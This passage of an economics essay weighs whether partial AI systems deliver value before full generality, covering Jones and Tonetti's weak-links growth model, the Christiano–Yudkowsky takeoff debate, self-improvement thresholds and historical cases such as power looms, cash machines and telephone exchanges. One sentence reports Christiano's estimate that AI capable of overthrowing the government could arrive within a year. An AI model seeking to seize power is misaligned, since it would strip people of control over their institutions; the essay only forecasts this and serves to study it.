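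To get these numbers, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. No official statistics record this, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry, all of which people could in principle do. The tool then estimated how far firms had automated each task at roughly ten-year intervals, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the results. In private business, the automated share rose from about a third of tasks in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023.

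They then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have become extraordinarily good at the tasks they already did in 1950, but those tasks would have become so cheap that further improvements hardly mattered. By 2023, machines' share of the country's income would have been almost zero, instead of 42 percent.

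Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of automation "heroic", and the result depends heavily on it. If firms had automated tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines' minimum advantage over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and most of the growth could have come from elsewhere. The loss from freezing automation also depends on σ. It is at least 57 percent when σ is 0.1 and 134 percent when σ is 0.5, which means that productivity would have fallen. The 87 percent figure also assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as quickly with no prospect of using them for anything new.

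If the finding is roughly right, it supports one part of Christiano's view. Most productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 depended on machines taking over more human work, even though none of them could do all of it. But growth in those decades never came close to the 19 percent a year needed to double output in four years.

### Two possible futures

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, machines take over tasks in research as well as in production. Better machines raise output, which pays for more research, which improves the machines further. Weak links slow this loop because research also depends on human tasks.

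In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of the private business sector since 1950. Growth in income per person rises only from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 percent richer than they would have been at constant growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their advantage over people grew by 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, and in practice something outside the model, such as a shortage of land or energy, would slow growth first.

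These figures come from the March 2026 draft, and growth is somewhat faster in later versions. In his May talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) showed growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the fast case.

The fast simulation ends abruptly, but growth builds up to that point gradually. In a simplified version that Jones and Tonetti use to explain it, each doubling of income takes slightly less than half as long as the last, so a one-year doubling follows one of about two years, which follows one of about four. This easily meets Christiano's condition for a slow takeoff. The same weak-links model can therefore produce either a century of ordinary growth or partial automation that transforms the economy while people still work in it.

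Whether machines eventually take over every task hardly matters at first. Jones and Tonetti ran each simulation with full automation, with a few percent of tasks always left to people, and with a case in between. In the slow simulation, the three paths look identical for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes under full automation, but if some tasks are always left to people, it eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

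### Speeding up the switch

Some critics accept the model's logic but expect machines to take over the weak links much sooner. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may go on caring for patients with dementia, rewiring old buildings and running kindergartens for several decades. Peter McCluskey, writing on his blog Bayesian Investor in July 2026, expects general-purpose robots to match people at most physical work around 2030, and machines to be doing whichever of these tasks growth requires by about then. He argues that σ stops mattering once people no longer do the tasks that hold back output, and he expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He also says that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the change.

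We can check his claim about σ with the formula for the case in which displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Let x be the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If machines are plentiful enough to keep their share of income steady, and people themselves do not improve, output per person grows each year by the factor

(1 − x)^(−1/(1−σ)).

For output per person to double in four years, this factor has to be about 1.19. If σ is 0.3, machines would have to take over more than 11 percent of the remaining tasks each year, roughly seven times the average pace that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the period since 1950. The required pace is over 13 percent at σ = 0.2 and about 8 percent at σ = 0.5. McCluskey is largely right, because the required pace varies by less than a factor of two within the range of σ that the evidence supports, while forecasts of the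 actual pace differ by much more.

The calculation also shows that output can double in four years without full automation. Machines would take over about 38 percent of the tasks people still do. If people do 19 percent of all tasks now, they would still do about 12 percent after four years. But the displaced workers would have to find other work quickly, and the tasks left at each stage might be harder to automate than the ones before.

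McCluskey's forecast is weaker evidence for the value of partial AI systems than it might seem, because his prediction of fast growth depends on robots soon becoming general enough to do nearly everything the economy needs. Someone who thinks the last few abilities will arrive late and together could agree with him about σ and still expect little growth until then.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) questioned how Jones and Tonetti represent innovation. In their model, research adds to a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. Coey expects companies to direct research at the tasks that hold back output, since anyone who automates those will earn the most. This is plausible, but companies have had the same incentive since 1950, so the historical pace of automation already reflects that incentive. His argument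 holds only if AI makes such targeted research easier than before. He thinks it might, by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. He also notes that the model has no separate process by which AI research improves AI itself.

Two of Coey's other suggestions would weaken the bottleneck more directly. The first is that AI could act as digital labor, so that companies could add workers by building data centers. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can already replace people completely at a task, so digital labor would mainly speed up that replacement. The second is that AI could make people better at the tasks they keep, whereas in the model each task is done by either a person or a machine. A nurse whose AI system writes up notes and spots early signs of illness may look after more patients, although the nurse remains essential. Jones and Tonetti could treat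 the notes as a separate, automated task, but advice that improves the nurse's own decisions is harder to fit into their model. If such help is common, it would strengthen the weak links while people still do those tasks.

Other economists have built models in which growth accelerates much more. In their review of this research, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) found that automating production typically speeds up growth and lowers workers' share of income, and that automating research speeds up growth further. Jones and Tonetti cite the GATE model from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, as one of several that allow for explosive growth. In these models, growth can accelerate while people still have work, but how soon this happens depends on the assumed pace at which AI takes over tasks.

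### Bottlenecks in research

Many forecasts of explosive growth rely on AI speeding up research, so it matters whether research has weak links of its own. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) applies the task model to a laboratory with a fixed budget. An earlier study he co-wrote estimated how strongly researchers' contributions depend on one another in hundreds of fields, and the median estimate corresponds to a σ of about 0.5.

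Machines and other nonhuman inputs account for roughly a third of research spending. Benjamin Jones calculates that research would progress 2.25 times as fast if machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do. This assumes that laboratories can move the money they save to other tasks. With fixed inputs, research would progress only 1.5 times as fast. If AI improved only half of the nonhuman inputs, leaving telescopes, buildings and chemicals as they were, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

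The effect is far larger when AI also takes over tasks from researchers. The table again assumes that machines are infinitely good at every task they do.

| Share of researchers' tasks that AI takes over | Speed of progress compared with today |
|---|---|
| none | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 36 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

To speed up research tenfold, AI must take over slightly more than half of researchers' tasks, however well it does them. By this calculation, the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei has described could not achieve that speedup in a field where more than half of researchers' tasks involve handling samples, recruiting patients or doing other work outside a computer. It could do so in mathematics or software, where almost all the work happens in someone's head or on a screen.

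Partial AI systems would accelerate research enormously even if they took over only half of researchers' tasks. But the gains still have to reach the rest of the economy, and Benjamin Jones warns of a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field of research and slow fields hold back overall productivity. For example, a hundredfold acceleration in software research would do little to reduce the cost of building a house. He also argues that much smaller accelerations would matter a great deal in the long run. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

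Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and he regards bottlenecks as the weakest point in his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he considers an AI that automates 99 percent of what science and technology need. The AI might design experiments but not run them, or run them but fail to get regulators' permission to use the results. He accepts that the last 1 percent could then hold back progress, and that automating "almost everything" could be very different from automating everything.

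In the table of gains from unlimited output, with σ at 0.3, unlimited output of tasks that earn 99 percent of income makes the economy about seven times as large, while the gain from unlimited output of all tasks has no limit. An economy seven times as large would still be a transformation by any ordinary standard. Karnofsky's concession therefore weakens forecasts of explosive growth more than it weakens the claim that AI could change the economy while people still do part of the work.

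Karnofsky replies that AI might not need to automate the whole economy. It could be enough to fully automate the design and production of computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and perhaps space probes. Robots could then build more robots and the equipment to power them, even if nursing and teaching still needed people. This would avoid the weak links in the rest of the economy, but AI would have to automate every step from mines to chip factories, because any step that still needed people would hold back the others. Karnofsky acknowledges that he has not shown in detail how AI could do this.

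### What 2 percent is worth

Weak links limit what partial AI systems add to total output much more than they limit what those systems can earn. In his talk, Charles Jones estimated that unlimited software would make the United States only 2 percent richer. He put a third of 1 percent of American GDP at $100 billion, so a 2 percent gain is worth about $600 billion a year. A company that captured a tenth of that would take in $60 billion a year, enough to pay for several $10 billion training runs.

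Such a market may not stay that large. When σ is below 1, customers spend a smaller share of their income on something as it becomes abundant, as happened with computers. AI companies therefore have a strong reason to move into work that people still do, where prices remain high.

That market is far larger. By Jones and Tonetti's rough division, cognitive work earns about a third of American GDP, or around $10 trillion a year. If AI took over 1 percent of that work at half the price, the companies selling it would earn $50 billion a year. Even if all the workers it replaced found equally valuable work elsewhere and the computing cost nothing, GDP would rise by only about a third of 1 percent. Investors could therefore have good reason to fund partial AI systems long before those systems had much effect on growth. To pass Christiano's test, AI would have to keep taking over new tasks several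 times faster than machines have since 1950.

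## Could most of the value appear only once AI is fully general?

In weak-link models, machines take over a few more tasks each year. If instead one new ability let AI take over most of the remaining tasks at once, earlier systems might add little, and nearly all the growth would come afterwards. Some people expect this because of the nature of intelligence. Others point to laws that block modest improvements, the work of fitting AI into firms, or abilities that language models still lack.

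### Chimpanzees and generality

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) drew opposite lessons from the fact that chimpanzees have brains built much like ours but almost none of our effect on the world. Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's design but less than a tenth of the impact, because they are not general. Building the first nuclear power plant required chemistry, metallurgy and many other skills that no animal's ancestors had needed. Human ancestors evolved to chip handaxes, make water pouches and outwit one another, but much the same brains could later learn the skills needed to build a power plant. Since evolution adds only a few genes at a time, Yudkowsky concludes that a small change in design can bring ability in many fields at once.

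Christiano calls the corresponding point in AI the universality threshold. A system above it could reach any level of ability by learning on its own, given enough time. If systems just below the threshold are like chimpanzees, nobody will pay much for them.

Christiano answers that chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution never selected them for usefulness. A chimpanzee slightly better at making tools or passing on knowledge would hardly have had more surviving offspring, so evolution could go a very long time without making simple changes that would have produced those abilities. AI developers select for usefulness directly. If universality is valuable, Christiano expects them to accept high costs and slow speeds to get it as early as possible. The first universal AI might be able to learn any office job but need two years and $1 million of computing for each one. A few firms would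 buy it, and more would do so as the cost fell.

Yudkowsky finds it plausible that the first universal AI will be weaker than a person. But he doesn't think it would need years to become much stronger, since its developers could quickly give it a hundred times as much computing power. It might also start with skills that early humans lacked, such as writing software and doing exact arithmetic.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply. He was about 50 percent confident that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only 30 percent confident that developers will always pursue every simple, powerful improvement to their AI. He doubted that anyone would have predicted the enormous benefits of culture before seeing an example. Developers also leave most of the design to an automatic training process,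 and they may have to train on what is easy to measure rather than on what they want, so their training could miss an important ability as evolution did.

Ngo's essay also describes how a gradual improvement could have abrupt effects. Suppose that each learner copies a skill correctly with probability q and then passes it on to one other person. The skill reaches an average of 1/(1 − q) people, including its inventor. Raising q from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles that average from 10 to 20, and raising it to 0.99 increases it to 100. A species that became slightly better at copying could therefore accumulate far more knowledge. AI agents that build on one another's work might improve in the same way.

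An animal has to do everything it needs to survive, while people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities. Ngo makes this point in a footnote, but it is the most important difference between chimpanzees and AI for judging the value of partial AI systems. A chimpanzee with a superb memory still has to find food, but a program with a superb memory and no common sense can be useful to someone who has common sense. The chimpanzee argument shows that ability can jump after a small change in design, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system below the threshold is worth to people who can use it for part of their work.

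Yudkowsky asked where one could find a nonhuman primate that can drive with only ten times a person's accident rate. Waymo's cars already carry paying passengers, although they can do almost nothing else. Language models can do a much wider range of tasks. In 2021, Yudkowsky considered GPT-3 less deeply general than a chimpanzee, but he accepted that a shallow system might have a huge impact. He thought this could happen but saw no particular reason why it had to.

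### The chain reaction

Christiano also argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that a nuclear pile behaves completely differently at neutron multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. If AI research works this way, an AI just below the threshold could look disappointing shortly before a slightly better one began improving itself rapidly.

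The analogy leaves out human researchers, who keep making improvements of their own. Suppose they contribute S improvements a month and each improvement, whoever made it, lets AI make k more the following month. While k is below 1, the total settles at

S/(1 − k)

improvements a month. The table shows how much faster research would eventually become, and how long it would take to get nearly there.

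| k | Eventual pace compared with people alone | Time to reach nine tenths of that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 months |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 22 months |
| 0.99 | 100 times | 19 years |
| 0.999 | 1,000 times | 192 years |

AI well below the threshold can thus already double the pace of research. Crossing the threshold also changes little at first. If k were 1.001 and each round of improvement took a month, the number of improvements AI makes from its own earlier work would double only every 693 months, or 58 years. A nuclear reaction grows quickly because each generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. For AI research to take off as suddenly, k would have to rise well above 1 or each round would have to take far less than a month. At k = 1.5, the doubling time would be less than two months.

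Both could happen, since AI can test many changes to software in hours. The analogy therefore shows that self-improvement could have a threshold, but how sudden the change would be depends on numbers that the analogy doesn't include. As an illustration, Christiano suggested that once AI has doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each continued to take half as long as the last, the whole series would finish within a year.

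Christiano now thinks such a change could be close. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. World output is growing at about 3 percent, so such AI would arrive before weaker systems had transformed the economy by the measure he proposed in 2018. His four-year doubling could still come first only if output took several years to respond.

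### Laws that block small improvements

Yudkowsky also argues that modest improvements in AI will hardly affect output because laws and bureaucracies will cancel them out. He believes that rich countries have built an economy that "rejects improvement based on small amounts of cleverness". He says that allowing more immigration and housing would already raise output a great deal, but governments forbid both. Flawless machine translation would not let a company hire someone who cannot get a visa. In his view, large gains would have to wait for AI that could overcome these barriers, by persuading voters and officials or by ignoring them.

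How abruptly the value arrives depends on the kind of barrier. Suppose a medical device needs $50 million of trials before anyone can sell it. An AI that adds $40 million to the device's value won't get it to market, but one that adds $60 million will. Trial costs vary across products, so as AI gets better, more products become worth testing and total output can rise smoothly. A ban, as in the case of e-gold, still applies however much the product improves.

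Christiano thought that less regulated industries left enough room for growth. He described a future in which Google and similar companies grew to between 10 and 20 percent of the American economy. Google alone made up about 1 percent when he said this. But a small free sector has to grow extremely fast to double the whole economy's output in four years. If regulation holds half the economy at its present size, the other half has to triple, which requires growth of 32 percent a year. If only a quarter can grow, it has to become five times as large, which requires 50 percent a year. If only a tenth can grow, it has to grow 82 percent a year. The true requirements are higher still, because goods that become abundant also become cheaper and count for less in total output.

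Regulation could therefore keep AI from passing Christiano's test for a long time, but it is a weaker reason to think that partial AI systems will earn little. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would bet on a lightly regulated product such as the coding program Codex. He could also imagine AI companions becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry within ten years.

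AI does not yet do most of the work even where the law permits it, which suggests that law is not the main obstacle. Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, spent over 100 hours building language-model tools to help produce it. No regulator stopped him from using a model to tidy transcripts or choose clips, but he rated the results five out of ten and kept paying people to do the work. OpenAI's agents don't need a license to write code either, yet they fail at most of the company's complex coding tasks.

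In heavily regulated fields, regulators have often approved AI systems before they were widely used. Radiologists have been slow to use the many models that American regulators have cleared. Driverless taxis had to wait for permits, and California's suspension of Cruise shows how quickly a regulator can halt a service. But Waymo also needed years of engineering before its cars could travel without a driver. These cases suggest that the systems' own limits explain much of the gap that Yudkowsky attributes to law, though the comparison is not controlled, since medicine and driving differ from office work in many ways besides regulation.

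### The drop-in worker

Even where AI is legal and capable, a firm may have to rebuild its software and procedures to use it. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says that intermediate models take so much tedious work to integrate that most of the value could be delayed until a much more convenient system arrives. A "drop-in remote worker" would need much less of this work, because it could join a company as a new employee does, by reading documents, attending video calls and using the same programs as everyone else. If it arrives before firms have finished integrating the intermediate models, the value of AI could rise suddenly, which Aschenbrenner calls a "sonic boom".

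Aschenbrenner expected such a worker by about the end of 2027. He said it would need to learn the background that a new employee picks up in the first month, use a computer as people do, and work on a problem for weeks instead of minutes. He thought that models already had most of the necessary intelligence and that fairly small changes in training could let them use it. He said the jump in value could be "somewhat discontinuous".

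A firm that expects the drop-in worker soon also has a reason to ignore the systems that come before it. Suppose that integrating an intermediate model costs C and takes L years, after which it saves b a year until the drop-in worker replaces it in year T. The work pays only if

b × (T − L) > C.

If integration takes a year, costs $3 million and then saves $4 million a year, the firm should go ahead if the drop-in worker is more than 21 months away. Aschenbrenner expected it three and a half years after he wrote, so the firm would have made $7 million after costs. It would have had reason to wait only if integration took longer than two years and nine months. His argument is therefore most convincing for large, slow organizations, and it becomes stronger for everyone as the expected date approaches.

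Slow integration can also explain only part of the jump. Suppose intermediate models could save 30 percent of a firm's office work, but the firm has saved only 10 percent when a drop-in worker arrives and raises the total to 60 percent. Of that 50-point jump, 20 points are savings the intermediate models could already have provided. The other 30 come from the new system's greater ability, and the firm would have gained them suddenly even if it had fully integrated the intermediate models.

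In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel agreed that a truly humanlike AI would spread quickly. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and the company could copy an AI that had already worked well, whereas hiring a stranger is risky. He quoted the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who compared such an AI to skilled immigrants and observed that they join a new economy immediately. An immigrant doctor, though, may need years to get a license, and Aschenbrenner himself expected the law to slow AI in medicine and legal work.

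Patel argues that slow adoption is an excuse for the abilities that current AI systems lack. Companies hire new people all the time, he says, and would hire AI as readily if it could do the work. If he is right, today's models have less unused value than Aschenbrenner supposed, and a sudden rise in value would have to come from new abilities.

AI systems in 2026 have some of what Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker needs. He estimated that a person's thinking over a 40-hour week would be about 240,000 tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, while GPT-4 could use only hundreds coherently. Agents can now complete some tasks of that length. Giving them background knowledge still takes work. Latent Space's *Agents Prompt People*, an October 2026 interview about financial work at a company called Arca, describes agents with persistent memory, workflows that last for days and a custom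 harness, the software built around a model to manage its work. A drop-in worker would make this kind of integration unnecessary, but at least one firm has found it worth doing in the meantime.

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the release of any one system will matter as much as Aschenbrenner's argument requires. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He takes the possibility of self-improving AI seriously, but expects jobs to change radically and people to adapt. Even a drop-in AI worker could arrive in stages, first handling a day's work without special preparation and later a month's. The drop-in argument gives a good reason to expect the value of AI to lag behind its abilities and then catch up quickly, but no reason to expect the abilities themselves to arrive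 together.

### Learning on the job

Patel thinks the most important ability AI lacks is learning from experience. His human editors became good by noticing small mistakes and finding out what his audience liked. A language model may start out better than a new editor, but what it learns about his preferences disappears at the end of the session. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next. In June 2025, he estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of office jobs would disappear.

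Most AI products work this way because developers fix a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, before releasing it. A chatbot that remembers a customer's name is looking it up in a separate database, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Such a database can hold facts and instructions, but Patel doubts that it can hold the skill an editor gains from six months of practice.

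How much an employer loses when an AI doesn't improve with experience depends on the job. Suppose a new employee's work is worth 40 an hour at first, improves by 10 each month and levels off at 100 after half a year, while an AI's work is always worth 60 an hour. Over a three-month job the employee averages 55, so the AI is better. Over two years the employee averages 92.5, and the AI provides about two thirds as much value. Many firms would accept that at a tenth of the wage, but a firm that cannot use work worth less than 80 an hour would not use the AI even if it were free.

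Many tasks are also too small to justify training a model. Patel describes a biologist who has to judge whether dots on her slides are a certain type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her this would be easy to train for, but another laboratory prepares its slides differently and would need its own training. If training costs $20,000 and saves $5,000 of the biologist's time, she will keep checking the slides herself. An AI that learned as cheaply as an assistant would make a vast number of such tasks worth automating, so Patel expects a "huge discontinuity" in value once developers solve this problem. Copies of the same AI could also pool what they learned in different jobs.

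He does not expect developers to solve it all at once. Competition pushes them to release improvements early, so he predicted a flawed version would come first. By December 2025 he thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years, with useful progress along the way. As training for a new task becomes cheaper, the most valuable tasks become worth automating first. A researcher who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, described a similar path in a comment on Patel's June essay. Developers might retrain a model on its recent work every week, then every day, before they find a more elegant method.

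Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, thought Patel had exaggerated the importance of learning. He wrote that other weaknesses held AI back on most useful tasks. It could not yet match software engineers given three hours, usually because it was a poor agent or became confused. Since then, METR's measured horizon on software tasks has grown from about two hours to about a week, although AI still does not learn on the job as people do. This is good evidence for Greenblatt's view in software, where code and tests record much of what an agent needs to know. It is weaker evidence about editing or management, where much of the knowledge needed exists only in people's heads.

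Patel gives another reason the value might come late. In some professions the best people contribute far more than average ones, so an AI that matches an average worker may be worth surprisingly little, while one that matches the best could be worth an enormous amount. This pattern fits AI research, where companies pay a few people fortunes. But most of the tens of trillions of dollars that office workers earn each year goes to people of ordinary ability, and their employers evidently think the work is worth paying for.

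Patel's forecasts have become bolder since 2025. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said in November that he expects superintelligence by 2030. He had once given even odds that AI would learn on the job like a person by 2032. He still considers it "totally wrong" to think that GPT-6 could automate all office work, because the models' ability to learn is limited. But in December 2025 he had predicted that AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all such work. On his view, partial AI systems can be very valuable even if human-level learning would be worth far more.

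### A different kind of AI

Byrnes argued in 2025 that the AI that will matter most will not be a later version of today's language models. He expects it to work more like the brain and to learn mainly from experience. Language models acquire human skills early because they imitate human writing. A brainlike system would have to build its knowledge from scratch, so it would be of little use until its developers had done most of the work. He thinks that once it could do anything impressive that language models cannot, superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of further research. *AI 2027* puts the corresponding effort in the millions of person-years.

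Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, also thinks that language models lack something essential. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an October 2026 podcast from Sequoia Capital, he said that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, so they have a commercial interest in this view. But their company also shows that entrepreneurs are trying the alternative before it works well, as Christiano would expect.

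People who expect a slower takeoff reply that a new kind of AI would also begin with inefficient versions. The first might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain and run only in a large data center. Developers could combine it with language models, or train it partly by imitation, and sell the result well before the new AI worked without such help. Chess and Go programs took many years to improve from the level of a weak human player to that of a champion. Byrnes answers that imitation might hinder a system that learns by working things out for itself, and that existing neuroscience research would help developers fill in the remaining details quickly.

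Even if Byrnes is right about the final system, language models could transform the economy first. Christiano told him that in that case he would care much less about whether they were "real" general intelligence. In a 2023 exchange, Christiano also tried to quantify the evidence from AI revenue. He considered someone who believes that AI will stop short of transforming the economy, and that its annual revenue could peak anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with equal probability for each tenfold step. Reaching $1 billion rules out two of the six steps, which shifts the odds towards the gradual view by a factor of 1.5. Reaching $100 billion rules out four, for a factor of 3 in total.

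Byrnes objected that he had never made such a prediction. He said that his theory of intelligence cannot be used to work out how much money language models will make, just as the law of conservation of energy cannot be used to work out the half-life of tritium. He had known for years that programs could earn at least $1 billion from translation alone. The objection is fair, but it also means that his theory gives no reason to expect language models to earn little.

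Byrnes separately guessed that language models would mainly assist skilled people and that their effect might level off at about that of the automobile or the internet. This guess does conflict with Christiano's forecast. The first part looks less likely now that agents can finish a week's work in some fields, but the second is still possible. An industry with the impact of the internet would be worth a great deal to its investors and customers, yet world output could still be growing by only a few percent a year when a different kind of AI arrived.

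## Did earlier machines pay before they automated the whole job?

Machines have been taking over parts of jobs for more than two centuries, so history offers some evidence about whether people buy a machine before it can do the whole job. Jones and Tonetti's estimates suggest that automation as a whole paid well after 1950, but they don't show whether any particular machine was worth its price while it did only part of a job. Power looms, cash machines and automatic telephone exchanges are three of the best-documented cases. By contrast, General Motors spent heavily on robots in the 1980s and got little in return.

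### Power looms

To weave cloth, a loom raises some of the long warp threads and lowers others, and a shuttle carries a cross thread through the gap. A comb then pushes the new thread against the finished cloth. A handloom weaver did all this by hand and foot, on one loom at a time. The first power looms did these steps with water or steam power. According to *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen 2008), a skilled weaver could usually run two power looms at once, each faster than a handloom.

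Weavers still did the parts of the job that the loom didn't. When the shuttle ran out of thread, the loom stopped and the weaver put in a full bobbin. Weavers also tied broken threads and freed shuttles that had stuck in the cloth. James Bessen, who studies technology and work at Boston University, shows that these interruptions largely determined how much a loom produced.

Suppose a bobbin lasts five minutes and takes one minute to replace. If the loom runs twice as fast, the bobbin lasts two and a half minutes, so each cycle takes 3.5 minutes instead of six and output rises by 71 percent. Even an infinitely fast loom would produce only six times as much cloth as the original loom, because each bobbin would still take a minute to replace. Faster looms also made a quick weaver more valuable, since halving the replacement time raises output by 9 percent on the slower loom and by 17 percent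 on the faster one.

By 1902, an American weaver produced over 25 times as much cloth per hour as a weaver a century earlier. Output per loom had risen almost fourfold, and each weaver ran seven or eight looms. Bessen estimates that new inventions explain only about a doubling in the number of looms per weaver, and that the rising cost of labor explains very little. The published version, *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen 2012), attributes much of the gain to better workers, who spent less time watching the looms. A beginner might keep a loom running only 20 percent of the time. Partial automation therefore became more profitable as weavers got better at the work they still did.

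*Toil and Technology* (Bessen 2015) reports that power looms automated 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century. Mills then had to sell 50 times as much cloth to keep the same number of weavers, and they sold even more, so factory weaving jobs increased. Weavers' wages also rose sharply compared with other workers' late in the century. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2017) finds that in textiles, steel and cars, employment grew along with productivity as long as demand responded strongly to lower prices, and fell once demand stopped responding so strongly. The United States had only 13,900 operators of knitting and weaving machines in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations*.

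Many handloom weavers had worked at home, so factory jobs alone don't show how the power loom affected workers. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but the MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) shows that handloom weavers outnumbered all of Britain's cotton factory workers until 1833. Their numbers held up long after their pay had collapsed. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report that handloom weavers' real wages more than halved after 1806, and that a smaller number of lower-paid power-loom workers eventually replaced several hundred thousand of them. Mill owners and cloth buyers gained from the partly automatic loom at these weavers' expense.

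Better evidence on individual firms comes from Fukui, a silk-weaving district in Japan. The number of power looms there rose from almost none in 1905 to over 7,000 in 1914, after electricity and cheaper Japanese-made looms had arrived. *Factory Automation, Labor Demand, and Market Dynamics* (Kawaguchi, Okazaki and Zhu, 2025) compares factories that adopted power looms with others in the same town or village. Output per worker doubled or tripled, but the adopters kept about as many female weavers as before and employed roughly 50 percent more men, mostly to maintain the machines. Wages rose by only about 10 percent, so the owners kept most of the gain.

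Across the district, however, female employment fell by 20 to 30 percent because low-wage, low-productivity factories closed. Someone who studied only the factories that adopted the power loom would have concluded that it put no weavers out of work.

### Cash machines

American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and had more than 400,000 by 2015. The machines took over two of a teller's most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits. Tellers kept helping small businesses and customers with unusual problems, and spent more of their time selling financial products. Customers could also get cash when the bank was closed.

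Bessen explains why tellers' jobs survived. He writes that the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened 43 percent more of them in cities. The story has become a standard example of automation that does not destroy jobs.

The details support it less well. *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (Hannan and Hanweck, 2008), a Federal Reserve paper, gives the same figures of 20 and 13, but for all of a branch's employees, not only its tellers. If the average branch went from 20 employees to 13 while the number of branches rose by 43 percent, total branch employment fell by about 7 percent.

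Banks had other reasons to open branches. The number of commercial bank branches rose by 39 percent between 1988 and 2006, but many of them replaced branches of savings associations, a similar kind of lender. The combined total rose by only 12 percent, more slowly than the population. States were also lifting their limits on branches, a change that Hannan and Hanweck associate with about 10 percent more branches in urban areas. They also found that individual branches shrank most where the number of branches grew fastest. This fits Bessen's explanation, but it would also happen if banks were opening small counters in supermarkets.

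The growth in tellers' jobs may have had even less to do with the machines. The University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010. But Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, says the number was broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. If both are right, most of the growth came in the 1970s, when cash machines were still rare. Employment then stayed stable alongside the machines for three decades, but there is little evidence that they increased it.

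Teller employment fell after customers began banking on their phones. In 2025, 9 percent of customers used branches as their main way of banking, down from 36 percent in 2007. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* reports 339,200 tellers in 2025, about 43 percent fewer than in 2010, and projects a further fall of 13 percent by 2035. Customers had fewer reasons to visit a branch, so banks needed less of the work that cash machines had left to people, even though no machine could do everything a teller did.

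### Telephone exchanges

In early telephone networks, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889 and offered it to the Bell System, AT&T's group of telephone companies, which did not reply, according to the Richmond Fed. Some independent companies bought his switches for small rural exchanges where they could not easily provide an operator around the clock. So an early, limited version of the technology found a market, though not with the largest customer.

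AT&T opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919, and replaced its last manual one, on an island off California, in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company records, newspapers and census data to find out why this took so long. Part of the reason was that the automatic switches AT&T tested in the early 1900s neither saved much money nor improved the service. Switches took another decade to match human operators for speed and accuracy.

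The other difficulty was that AT&T had built its whole business around operators. They timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing, looked up numbers and helped callers in an emergency. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits. A dial with only numbers could not handle the names, so AT&T printed letters next to the numbers. It also had to supply new telephones and directories, rewire exchanges, hire mechanics, change its accounting and teach millions of people to dial. Regulators had to approve any change in prices.

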